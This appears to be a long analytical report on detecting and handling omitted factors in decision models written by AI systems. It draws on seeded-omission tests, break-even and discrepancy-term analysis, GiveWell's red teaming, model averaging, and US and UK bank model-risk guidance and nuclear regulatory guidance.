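4. Shuffle the models and give them to the reviewer with the same instructions and budget it would have in a real audit.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which models are decoys compare the reviewer's reports with the experts' lists. Decide beforehand what counts as a match, so that a vague remark about "implementation" doesn't count as finding incomplete use.
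6. Report recall separately for dropped requirements and absent factors, along with the share of decoys that had false alarms.

The experts should look at the false alarms before counting them, because a reviewer may find a real omission in a supposedly complete model.

Twenty seeded omissions give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's recall. If the reviewer finds 14 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If it finds 70 out of 100, the interval is 60% to 78%.

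An auditor can use a reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates to estimate the chance that a model has an omission even though the reviewer reported none. Suppose 30% of new models have one material omission, and the reviewer finds 70% of such omissions and raises a false alarm on 20% of complete models. Of 1,000 models, 300 have an omission, and the reviewer misses 90 of them. The reviewer also correctly reports no omission in 560 of the 700 complete models. The chance that a model with a clean report has an omission is 90/650, or about 14%, roughly half the 30% chance before the review.

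### Why planted gaps may be easier to find

Seeded omissions can also be used to estimate how many natural ones exist. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 seeded omissions and 12 natural ones, the estimated natural total is 12/0.8 = 15, which leaves three unfound. Briand and colleagues trace this method to a 1972 proposal by Mills for testing software. It works only if seeded and natural faults are equally easy to find, and they cite a later objection that seeded faults are much easier to find.

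The same is probably true of omissions. A careless deletion leaves traces, such as an unused input or a total that no longer adds up. If the auditor plants omissions in a published model, an AI reviewer may remember the original. Whoever plants an omission also has to think of the factor first, so the test can't include factors nobody has thought of.

The choice of decoys can also make a test too easy. In the peer-review study, Liu and colleagues took 25 sentences from one paper and turned each into a claim that the paper lacked that content. An AI checker had to reject these claims for the original paper and accept them for an unrelated one. It was right 48 times out of 50. An unrelated paper lacks almost everything in the original, whereas a model with a seeded omission differs from the complete version by only one factor.

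In the spreadsheet studies, inspectors found real errors about as often as planted ones. This is some evidence to the contrary, but the comparison covers errors of all kinds, not just omissions.

Auditors can make the test more realistic by planting omissions that earlier AI systems made. The documents in the NASA tests contained real defects that writers had made while drafting them or that developers had later discovered. For example, if an earlier AI system left the transplant state out of a liver model, auditors could remove that state from liver models in the test set.

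Even then, an auditor would be safer treating the measured recall as an upper limit. In the example above, if the reviewer were only half as likely to find natural omissions as seeded ones, its recall for natural omissions would be 40%. The 12 it found would imply a total of 30, with 18 remaining instead of three.

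## Could a missing factor change the decision, and should it be added?

One large missing factor may matter more than ten small ones, so an auditor with a list of omissions has to work out which of them could change the decision. Adding such a factor doesn't always improve the model, because a poor estimate of it can do more harm than leaving it out.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis shows how large an omitted factor's effect must be to reverse the decision. The chlorination model gives a cost of about $16,700 per death averted, and the funder's limit is $20,000. If an omitted factor leaves a share *m* of the benefit, the true cost per death averted is $16,667/*m*. This exceeds the limit when *m* is below 0.83, so the factor reverses the decision if it removes more than about 17% of the benefit. The decision also changes if the true price per person is above $2.40, rather than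 the $2 used in the model.

The auditor doesn't need a precise estimate of the factor, only a judgement about which side of the break-even point it falls on. Nobody needs a survey to suspect that more than 17% of families might not use the chlorine. (Robustness values apply the same reasoning to an unmeasured variable in a regression.)

Omissions that are harmless individually can reverse the decision together. Suppose that muddy water removes 10% of the benefit, and that chlorine losing strength in storage removes 10% of what is left:

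| Omitted factors | Share of benefit left | Cost per death averted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $16,700 | Fund |
| Muddy water | 90% | $18,500 | Fund |
| Weak chlorine | 90% | $18,500 | Fund |
| Both | 81% | $20,600 | Reject |
| Both, and a benefit to older children that adds 10% | 89% | $18,700 | Fund |

An auditor who checked each factor separately would call both harmful ones immaterial. But the last row shows that an auditor who added only those two would reject a programme that deserves funding.

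A cutoff applied to each factor separately can exclude factors that matter when combined. According to *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, the charity evaluator GiveWell adjusts its models for an overlapping programme when it expects the overlap to reduce the treatable disease burden by more than 10%. Programmes that prevent malaria deaths indirectly probably reduce the cost-effectiveness of bed nets by about 5% each, and perhaps by up to 20% together. GiveWell leaves these effects out because they are very uncertain and would hardly change how health programmes rank against one another. The second reason is reasonable when the decision is a ranking, since a factor that affects every option equally can't change the order. It is weaker when a programme has to meet a fixed threshold. GiveWell also notes that the omission could matter more when it compares health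 programmes with programmes that raise incomes.

For an optimization model, the auditor only has to check whether the best plan satisfies the missing constraint, and solve the model again if it doesn't.

### Errors that nobody has named

Break-even analysis needs a named factor, but discrepancy terms can also allow for errors nobody has identified, if someone is willing to guess their size.

Strong and colleagues placed the 48 terms in their exercise-on-prescription model by working backwards from the result. At each formula, they asked whether it would give the true answer if all its inputs were true. For example:

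- The net benefit is the value of the extra QALYs minus the extra cost. This is true by definition, so it needs no discrepancy term.
- The extra QALYs come only from heart disease, stroke and diabetes. Exercise may prevent other diseases or cause injuries, so this formula gets a term.
- The lifetime cost of a disease is its annual cost times the years a patient lives with it. This is wrong if patients who live longer with the disease have different annual costs, so it gets a term too.

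The team also calculated how much each term contributed to the uncertainty in the net benefit *Z*. For a term *δᵢ*, this main effect index is

var(E[*Z* | *δᵢ*]) / var(*Z*)

The importance of a term *δᵢ* is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned its true value. The eight most important terms all concerned the share of people in each health state, such as the share with none of the three diseases. The pattern stayed much the same when the team doubled or halved the assumed size of the errors.

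The team assumed that the errors with and without the programme were independent, which probably exaggerates the importance of these terms. The programme leads only about 2.4% more people to take up exercise and keep it up, so even a small error under one option can be larger than the programme's effect. If the same error affected both options, most of it would cancel out.

The result still led the team to a real problem. The original model assumed that half of the people who took up exercise would keep it up permanently. In the revised version, half of those still exercising stop each year, and the risk of disease falls gradually over four years of exercise. This table compares the three versions:

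| Version | Mean net benefit per person | 95% interval | Chance of being cost-effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 0.77 |
| With discrepancy terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 0.66 |
| After remodelling | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 0.59 |

Adding the missing factor cut the estimated benefit by 71%, but the decision stayed the same because the mean net benefit was still positive. The discrepancy terms showed where to look for the factor, but a person still had to realize that people might give up exercise. The terms averaged zero, so they didn't indicate that the correction would be downward.

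Asking whether perfect inputs would produce the right answer also works well on the chlorination model. Even with the true number of child deaths and the true effect of full use, the formula would give the true number of deaths averted only if every household used the chlorine. If any level of use between 40% and 100% is equally likely, average use is 70%, and the estimated cost per death averted rises to $23,800.

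### What a better model is worth

Improving a model takes time and often new data, so an auditor may want to know whether the improvement is worth its cost. Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, call this the expected value of model improvement. Its upper limit is the value of learning the discrepancy terms exactly:

E[max NB(*d*, *δ*)] − max E[NB(*d*, *δ*)]

Here NB is the net benefit, *d* is the option chosen, and each maximum is over the options. The first term is the average net benefit if the decision-maker learns *δ* before choosing, and the second is the net benefit of choosing now.

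Suppose the charity says a device at the well doses all the water. The funder thinks there is an 80% chance this is true and a 20% chance the device treats only half. If the funder values averting a death at $20,000, the programme produces $2,400 of benefit per 1,000 people when the device works fully and $1,200 when it doesn't, at a cost of $2,000. The net benefit is either $400 or −$800.

- Funding now has an expected net benefit of 0.8 × $400 − 0.2 × $800 = $160.
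- Finding out first, and funding only if the device works fully, has an expected net benefit of 0.8 × $400 = $320.

Learning the truth is worth $160 per 1,000 people, or $16,000 a year for a programme that serves 100,000, so a $2,000 site visit is well worth paying for. But if the worst case were a device that treats 90% of the water, the funder would support the programme either way, and the visit would be worth nothing for this decision.

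Strong and colleagues calculated this value for an old model of two HIV treatments, one drug or two. The original model put the cost of the combination at £11,749 per extra year of life. They considered three possible faults separately:

| Possible fault in the model | Cost per life year, allowing for it | Value of learning its true size, per patient |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of death changes over time | £11,769 | £7.86 |
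| The second drug becomes less effective over time | £12,409 | £110.21 |
| A patient's future depends on past health states | £11,744 | £699.06 |

They valued a year of life at £12,000, close to the estimated cost, so that the decision would be in doubt. At £30,000, all the values were negligible. So the same fault can be worth fixing for one decision-maker and not for another.

The third fault has the highest value, £699, even though it barely changes the average cost. That figure partly reflects how vague the team's assumptions were, because they had little idea what form the error would take and allowed for a wide range of possibilities. All three figures are upper limits, because a real improvement usually adds inputs that are also uncertain. The calculation is most useful when the result is small, as with the £7.86, because the auditor can then leave that part of the model alone.

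### Averaging over alternative structures

Another approach is to build several models with different structures and average their results. If model *k* gives the estimate *yₖ* and has the weight *wₖ*, the average is the sum of *wₖyₖ*, with weights that add up to 1. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, describe ways to set the weights from data. One uses Akaike's information criterion,

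AIC = 2*p* − 2 log *L*

where *p* is the number of parameters and *L* is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data. The weights are proportional to exp(−AIC/2). If two models fit equally well and one has an extra parameter, their AICs differ by 2, and the simpler model gets 73% of the weight.

Their example compares two operations for a swollen abdominal artery. The newer operation had a 1.1% chance of being cost-effective under the main assumptions. Three of these assumptions concerned extra deaths, such as a higher rate of heart deaths after the newer operation. Dropping them one at a time raised the chance to 2.0%, 8.1% and 6.7%, but dropping all three together raised it to 52%. Testing only one assumption at a time would have made the answer look secure, as checking muddy water and weak chlorine separately did.

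Testing combinations used to take too much programming for most projects. *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI* (Rawlinson, Vinand and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI pipeline that edits an existing model to create the alternatives, runs them and checks whether the results are plausible. The pipeline produced over 100 variants from two published models. Two health economists reviewed the variants and found them "highly accurate", but the abstract gives no error rate. All four authors work for Estima Scientific, which built one of the tools NICE tested.

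The pipeline makes it easy to explore alternatives that someone has already thought of. A health economist supplied the structures, assumptions and settings to try, so a factor missing from that list would also be missing from all the variants.

Averaging has the same limit. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) proves that averaging leads to the best decisions under a wide range of conditions, but assumes the true structure is among the candidates. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) notes that it almost never is.

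Suppose three AI-generated chlorination models give $14,000, $16,700 and $19,000 per death averted, and all three assume full use. Any weighted average of these lies between $14,000 and $19,000. If only half of families use the chlorine, the corrected figures are $28,000, $33,400 and $38,000, all of which are above that range. More data might not help. Weights based on the probability that each model is true add up to 1 even if all three models are wrong, so as evidence accumulates, nearly all the weight can go to the least inaccurate one.

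*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites an argument that a mixture of models can come closer to the truth than any one of them, even when all of them are wrong. Averaging works best when the models' errors differ. *Bayesian Aggregation* also describes stacking, which chooses the models' weights by how well the combined forecast predicts data not used in fitting. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) develops this method for cases where none of the candidate models is true.

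Estimating either kind of weight requires data on the outcome, which are rarely available for cost-effectiveness models. Strong and colleagues note that two-year data on a drug can help an analyst choose between some parts of a ten-year model, but the other parts remain untested. The analyst would have to set the remaining weights by judgement.

Once someone has identified a missing factor, adding it to one model as an uncertain number is usually better than averaging a model that includes it with one that doesn't. Bojke, Claxton and colleagues, in *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, recommend this because the analyst can then calculate whether further research on the factor is worthwhile. For chlorination, averaging would combine a model that assumes full use with one that assumes some lower figure, while a single model with an uncertain term for use would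 let the analyst calculate how much a survey is worth.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

An auditor can also allow for the possibility that the whole model is unsound without knowing what is wrong with it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do this for estimates of catastrophic risk. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

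P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

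Two of their historical examples involve omitted factors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. A better review might have caught that omission. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from the rate at which it was losing heat. He left out the heat supplied by radioactive decay, which no reviewer could have suggested because nobody then knew about it.

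Ord and colleagues say that correcting for possible flaws matters little when the estimated probability is moderate, changing 10% to perhaps 10.001%. This assumes that flaws are rare. They put the chance of a serious flaw at at least one in a thousand, based partly on retraction rates for scientific papers, but AI-generated models lack important factors far more often.

In the chlorination example, the random draws gave an 80% chance of meeting the funder's limit. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model lacks an important factor and that, if it does, the programme has only a 20% chance of meeting the limit. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If a review finds nothing and the 30% falls to 14%, as in the earlier example, the overall chance rises to 72%. The inputs are guesses, but 62% is still more realistic than 80%, which leaves out the chance of an omission.

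A flaw can also make the estimate too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues accept this objection for ordinary estimates. Their correction raises the figure only because the figure starts so close to zero that allowing for almost any error will increase it.

A second argument reduces the uncertainty if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Another model written from the same brief probably would share them. Comparing counts of child deaths in villages with and without chlorine would be better, because it doesn't assume any particular level of use.

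### When adding a factor makes the estimate worse

Leaving out a factor creates a bias, while including it adds the error in its estimate. The expected squared error of an estimate is

bias² + variance

Suppose that omitting a factor biases the result by 10%, and that including the only available estimate of it would add a standard error of 20%. The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 with the factor omitted and 0.2² = 0.04 with it included, so the incomplete model is closer to the truth on average. Jackson and colleagues give the same reason for not always using the largest model, which tends to predict worse when it has too little data.

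In practice nobody knows that the bias is exactly 10%, or they would simply subtract it. A more realistic assumption is that such factors typically change the result by about 10% in either direction. The best response is then to include the factor but make only part of the estimated adjustment. With normal distributions, the right share is

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 20%

If the noisy estimate suggests a 30% reduction, the auditor should reduce the result by 6%. The typical error is then about 9%, compared with 10% for leaving the factor out and 20% for using the estimate in full. A builder who leaves the factor out and explains why therefore loses very little accuracy.

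This reasoning holds less well when several omissions bias the result in the same direction. Ignoring compounding, omitting *n* factors that each add a 10% bias gives an error of 10*n*%, while including them with independent standard errors of 20% gives 20√*n*%. Omission is better for one factor, the two errors are equal at 40% for four, and inclusion is better for five, at about 45% versus 50%. A builder can therefore have a good reason to leave out each factor and still produce a worse model than one that includes them all.

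Guidance in health economics says that a model should be only as complex as necessary, but Strong and colleagues point out that this doesn't help anyone decide how much complexity is necessary. They would add detail where the discrepancy terms have a large effect on the result and suitable data exist for the new inputs. If a factor could reverse the decision but no data exist for it, the expected value of model improvement can show whether the data are worth collecting.

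### Counting the same factor twice

A new factor may already be reflected in another of the model's estimates. For example, if the 10% reduction in deaths comes from a trial with incomplete household use, that figure already accounts for some non-use. The right adjustment is then the ratio of use in the programme to use in the trial. If use was 80% in the trial and will be 50% in the programme, and the effect is proportional to use, the multiplier is 50/80 = 0.625. This gives a cost per death averted of about $26,700, compared with $33,300 if the effect is multiplied by 0.5.

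Two models can also count the same benefit. In Burkina Faso, GiveWell expected malaria vaccines to reach 60% of eligible children and cut their mortality by 40%, and the eligible ages accounted for 60% of deaths under five. Multiplied together, these figures mean that vaccines would prevent about 14% of potential malaria deaths before a bed net campaign began. A bed net model that ignored the vaccines would count some of those prevented deaths again.

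Checking a total against its natural limit can expose this kind of error. GiveWell increases its count of malaria deaths by 75% to include deaths that malaria contributes to indirectly. In some Nigerian states, this implied that nearly all deaths were related to malaria. GiveWell now uses a smaller increase where malaria directly causes more of the deaths. In Lagos the increase is about 40%, which implies that malaria contributes to roughly three-quarters of deaths. A reviewer who never calculated the share of deaths related to malaria might have found each part of the original calculation reasonable.

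### One-sided critics and false alarms

Most people take a request for criticism as a request for reasons why a programme is worse than it looks. Adding only harmful factors can make an estimate less accurate, even if each factor is real, as when a model of malnutrition treatment also leaves out several benefits. Asking separately for factors that would raise the estimate and factors that would lower it easily reduces this problem.

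Asking for a fixed number of criticisms makes the problem worse. GiveWell's AI prompt asks for the best 15, however many real faults there are. If an auditor accepted 15 criticisms of the chlorination model and each removed 2% of the remaining benefit, 74% of the original benefit would be left. The cost per death averted would rise to $22,600 and the funder would reject the programme, even if most of the criticisms were wrong.

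False alarms do the most damage when an AI system repairs the model automatically. ReLoop's threshold tester flagged more than half of the correct optimization models in one test, and repairing a correct model might add a constraint that rules out the best plan. The repaired model will usually run just as well, so nothing will show that it is worse. An auditor can limit the damage by keeping the original, making one change at a time, and asking for evidence from outside the critique before accepting each change. This evidence matters most for changes that would reverse the decision.

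### What GiveWell's human red teaming changed

GiveWell is one of the few organizations that have recorded whether finding faults in their models changed what they did. Its *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes a review of its four main programmes in late 2023. About five researchers spent two weeks full-time on each programme, or roughly 40 person-weeks in total, with help from colleagues and outside experts. Most of the five had little experience with the programmes, which GiveWell saw as an advantage. They looked for ways the models' estimates could be too low as well as too high.

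The review identified four mistakes and ten other issues that needed more work. GiveWell predicted that addressing them would lead it to make $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and prevent a similar amount. Its later estimates were about $37 million made and $20 million prevented, out of about $340 million in total. Both are within the predicted ranges, but they depend on GiveWell's own judgement of how much credit the review deserves. For example, if it declined a $10 million grant and gave the review 70% of the credit, it counted $7 million. The figures also don't measure whether the new decisions were better.

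Most of the changes came from correcting wrong numbers rather than adding missing factors. Comparing several sources of disease data accounted for about $34 million of the grants made and $14 million of those prevented. For example, GiveWell found that its usual source greatly underestimated malaria in Chad, and directed over $29 million to malaria programmes there. Everything else in the review accounted for only about $3 million of grants made and $6 million of grants prevented.

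The clearest omission changed no grants. GiveWell had assumed in its models of bed net campaigns that only 5–10% of people would get nets from other sources. It now estimates that 25–30% of children under five would use such nets, which reduces the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20–25%. A reduction of that size would have reversed the decision in the chlorination example, but GiveWell still considered the bed net campaigns worth funding.

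GiveWell gave itself its lowest score for progress, 4 out of 10, on factors its models may miss. The main one was that vaccinating some children protects others. GiveWell had thought leaving this out might understate the benefits of vaccination by 40–100%. After talking to disease modellers, its best guess is 10–25%. If it had added the first estimate to the model straight away, it would have overstated the benefit, possibly by more than the omission understated it.

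The review also missed at least one serious concern. A reader later argued that the main analysis behind GiveWell's vitamin A estimates showed substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published.

One issue it did flag was that the models had become too complicated. The main model for bed nets had 225 lines, and GiveWell thinks the complexity led to at least two errors. It has since written versions of 15 to 25 lines for all its main programmes, but has made little progress on simplifying the full models. In one case it replaced a calculation for each location with a single 33% adjustment, because the detailed version was inaccurate in some circumstances.

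GiveWell has not recorded any grants that changed because of the simpler versions. The simpler versions should still help reviewers find omissions, because it is much easier to think about what is missing from 20 lines than from 225. A short version leaves some factors out on purpose, so the reviewer has to check the full model before reporting one as missing.

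## What do model risk rules and health agencies require?

GiveWell chose to review its models, but supervisors expect large banks to review theirs, because banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to set aside for losses. Model risk is the supervisors' term for the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model. Health agencies and nuclear regulators also have guidance on checking models, and the nuclear regulators deal with missing factors most directly.

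### What supervisors ask of a bank

Suppose a bank has $1 billion in mortgages. In three years out of four, 1% of the loans default and the bank loses 20% of the money on each. In the fourth year house prices fall, 5% default and the bank loses 50% on each. An AI system estimates the average yearly loss by multiplying the average default rate by the average share lost:

2% × 27.5% = 0.55%, or $5.5 million

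The true average is 0.75 × (1% × 20%) + 0.25 × (5% × 50%) = 0.775%, or $7.75 million. The model omits the dependence between defaults and the loss on each default, which rise together.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other US agencies, describes four practices that bear on omissions like this one:

- In a review of conceptual soundness, a validator examines the model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data, and may compare it with other models.
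- In effective challenge, objective experts criticize the model. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's results with what happened.
- Validators identify the model's limitations, and the bank documents its main design choices and tells users about the limitations.

Outcomes analysis could mislead the bank here. In a normal year the bank loses $2 million, so the model seems to overestimate losses, and there is a 42% chance of three normal years in a row. In a year when house prices fall, the bank loses $25 million. It therefore depends on a reviewer who asks beforehand whether the two rates move together. The agencies do not explain how a reviewer should identify missing factors, though they accept that "material model risk can remain" after rigorous validation.

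### The change in US guidance

The 2026 guidance replaced a 2011 version on April 17. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says the agencies kept conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring as the core of validation but described each far more briefly. In 2011 the agencies said that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence", and the new wording replaces incentives with independence.

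The agencies do not enforce the guidance, which they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. A footnote in the guidance explains the difference by stating that supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Supervisors would not criticize a bank merely for never reviewing its loss model, but they might if that failure put the bank in danger.

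The new definition of a model is also narrower than the old one, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. It covers complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories and excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets. The agencies also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which they describe as new and rapidly evolving.

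### When an AI system writes an ordinary model

These exclusions leave it unclear how to treat a conventional model whose code was written by a language model, such as a standard regression that predicts defaults from income and debt. The language model is generative AI, but the regression is a conventional statistical model, which the guidance covers. The definition does not depend on who wrote the code. The most natural reading is that the regression needs the same review as one written by a person, while the bank chooses its own controls for the language model.

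The case is harder if an AI agent rebuilds the regression and chooses new variables every month. Each month's regression is still a statistical model, but a bank might argue that the whole arrangement is agentic AI and therefore outside the guidance. An important variable could disappear from the regression between validations.

The exclusion of simple arithmetic may let more omissions through, because a formula can be simple as a result of its builder leaving factors out. The mortgage calculation multiplies two numbers, so a bank could reasonably treat it as simple arithmetic, yet it understates the average loss by 29%. The exclusion seems to depend on how simple the calculation is rather than the file type, so a large economic model in a spreadsheet would probably still count as a model.

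In April the agencies said they planned to ask "in the near future" for public comments on banks' use of AI. On July 9, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies don't appear to have issued it since. Examiners have already begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

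On November 4 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary language models. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The agency suggests that controls could be stricter where failure would have worse consequences. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated system that only helps with internal drafts.

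Judged by its consequences, an AI system that drafts loss models could need strict controls even though it might look harmless by that example, because its draft may determine how much the bank sets aside. The framework is not enforceable either, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that banks may adjust how independent their reviews are for each use.

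### The British approach

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks in the UK, published *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce the remaining risk.

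The British definition of a model is broader. It includes methods with qualitative results and does not exempt generative AI or simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so the mortgage calculation is more likely to be reviewed in Britain than in the United States.

Under the fifth principle, a bank can also handle a known omission with a post-model adjustment, which changes the result to reflect a risk that the model doesn't capture. In the mortgage example, the bank could add $2.25 million to the estimated loss until someone rebuilds the model. The adjustment is visible, so others can dispute its size.

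### Five kinds of validation in health economics

In health economics, the standard guidance comes from a joint task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making (SMDM). Eddy, Hollingworth, Caro and colleagues (2012), in *Model Transparency and Validation*, describe five kinds of validation. The table applies each to the liver transplants missing from the semaglutide model:

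| Kind | What the validator does | Could it reveal the missing transplants? |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Asks experts to judge the structure, data, assumptions and results | Yes, if an expert thinks of transplants |
| Verification | Checks that the program does what its designer intended | No |
| Cross-validation | Compares the model with others of the same problem | Yes, if another model includes them |
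| External validation | Compares results with recorded outcomes | Sometimes |
| Predictive validation | Compares forecasts with outcomes that happen later | Sometimes, but years later |

Checking face validity is the only way to find the omission without another model or outcome data, and it depends on experts noticing what is absent. The task force warns that cross-validation is less informative when the models share data or methods. Two AI-generated models built from the same brief would be an extreme case of this problem.

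External validation can fail to reveal that a model omits transplants, even when the data are good. If the model takes its death rates from a registry that includes transplant patients, those rates already reflect the lives transplants saved, so its predicted deaths may closely match the recorded deaths. The model still omits the cost of the operations, and a validator would notice this only by comparing costs as well.

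AI systems have greatly reduced the work of verification, as in NICE's trial of an automated checklist, but that doesn't help with an omission like this one.

NICE's rules deal mostly with disclosure and responsibility. In its position statement, *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024), NICE tells companies to declare and justify any use of AI in the evidence they submit. It also says that AI should support human judgement without replacing it, and that the company stays responsible for the result. Reviewers who see a declaration at least know that perhaps nobody chose the model's structure deliberately, which is a good reason to examine the structure first.

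### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear regulation

A nuclear plant's risk assessment uses fault trees, much larger than the one for the car that won't start, to estimate how often an accident might damage the reactor core. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2017), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), separates three kinds of uncertainty in such an estimate. Parameter uncertainty is about the numbers used. Model uncertainty is about how to represent something the assessment includes, such as how a pump's seals fail when they lose cooling. Completeness uncertainty is about risks the assessment leaves out. In health economics, "structural uncertainty" covers both model and completeness uncertainty.

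The NRC treats known and unknown omissions differently. If an analyst knows that an assessment leaves out fires, earthquakes or accidents during a shutdown, they can add the missing risk, show that it is too small to matter, or limit the decision to situations that the omission doesn't affect.

An analyst can show that a risk is too small to matter by using a bounding analysis, which replaces a detailed estimate with a deliberately pessimistic one. The NRC regards an increase in the frequency of core damage of less than one in a million per year as very small. Suppose a plant wants to change its maintenance schedule, and its assessment, which omits fires, puts the increase at 0.4 in a million. If a pessimistic calculation shows that fires add at most 0.3 in a million, the total is at most 0.7, and the plant doesn't need a detailed fire model for this decision. If fires could add 0.8, the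 total could reach 1.2, and the analyst has to study them in detail.

This is similar to break-even analysis, but the analyst has to justify an upper limit for the missing factor. For the chlorination model, a funder would need evidence that non-use removes no more than 17% of the benefit. Without that evidence, the model has to include non-use.

No calculation can put a limit on a risk that nobody has thought of. In 1978, a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the first major study of US reactor risk and concluded that fault trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense. The NRC therefore doesn't base decisions on a risk estimate alone. It also requires defence in depth (several barriers, so that one failure doesn't release radiation), safety margins, and monitoring after a change. These measures can protect people even if the fault trees left out the cause of an accident.

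### Builders and reviewers that are copies of each other

Bank supervisors want independent reviewers mainly because people have reasons to overlook faults in their own work or their manager's. A second copy of a language model has no financial stake in the outcome and can review a design without seeing how the first copy reached it. It could count as objective by that standard but still miss the same factors, since even systems from different suppliers overlook some of the same things.

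To find omissions, a reviewer has to notice what the builder missed. An auditor could test an AI reviewer on omissions that AI systems have actually made. If it found 60% of the omissions made by other systems but only 20% of those made by copies of itself, its clean reports on the copies' work would be weak evidence that nothing was missing. The Federal Reserve guidance describes a related problem, aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on the same assumptions, data or methods. A bank could assess this risk across all the models that one AI system has written.

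An AI reviewer also lacks the authority that effective challenge requires. It can criticize the mortgage model, but someone at the bank must be able to take the model out of use.

### Records that share the model's gaps

An AI system can write a model's documentation in seconds, including a convincing list of limitations. The list will probably mention uncertain inputs and simplifications that the system considered. If the system never considered household use when building the chlorination model, it may well omit it from the limitations too. In that case, a reviewer who checks the model against its documentation will find no discrepancy.

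A record is more useful if part of it is written before the model is built. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose. Someone who knows the subject could add a list of factors the model might need, and the AI system could then record whether it included each one, left it out for a stated reason, or found no data for it. Nuclear analysts do something similar when they set out which hazards and operating conditions an assessment should cover.

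### Margins and monitoring

The nuclear approach to unknown omissions also works outside nuclear power. A funder could require an estimate below $10,000 per death averted, so that a programme could lose half its benefit to unknown factors and still meet the real limit of $20,000. The chlorination programme, at $16,700, would fail. With a margin this large, the funder would also reject some good programmes, so it should base the margin on how much past estimates worsened after careful review.

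Monitoring would reject fewer good programmes. The funder could pay for one year, test the water in a sample of homes, and stop if fewer than 83% had enough chlorine. The test would detect low use, broken dispensers or late deliveries, even if nobody had listed them, because they all leave less chlorine in the water. It would not detect *Cryptosporidium*, which survives chlorine, so the funder would also need to track illness.

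## Which methods still work when there are thousands of models?

A funder can monitor one programme in the field or spend weeks reviewing its model, but AI systems can produce models far faster than people can review them. At Squiggle AI's launch prices, 1,000 Fermi estimates would cost $100 to $350. GiveWell's human reviewers spent about ten person-weeks on each programme. At that pace, one person would need roughly 200 years to review 1,000 models.

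This table compares the main methods. The figures come from different years and tasks, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Cost per model | Human time | Omissions it can find | False alarms | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for unused quantities | Almost nothing | None unless it flags something | Numbers in the brief or input sheet that never affect the result | Few | A table of the brief's numbers |
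| Falsification battery | About 25 solver calls | None unless it flags something | Dropped constraints and costs | None if the table of numbers is correct | An optimization model, and a human formulation to find missing constraints |
| Checks against data | Many quick simulations | Reading the flags | Missing variables that somebody recorded | 2% in one test | Recorded outcomes |
| Five more drafts from the same brief | $0.50 to $1.75 | Comparing the lists | Factors that appear in only some drafts | Not measured | The brief |
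| Questions before building | 2 to 10 questions | Answering them | Factors the user knows but left out | Some needless questions | Someone who can answer |
| OptArgus | Several AI calls | Reading the findings | Dropped requirements | 15% of correct models | The brief, mathematics and code |
| AI validation of a spreadsheet | 3.7 million tokens and 65 minutes of computing | Reading a report | Unused quantities and absent factors | Not measured | The spreadsheet |
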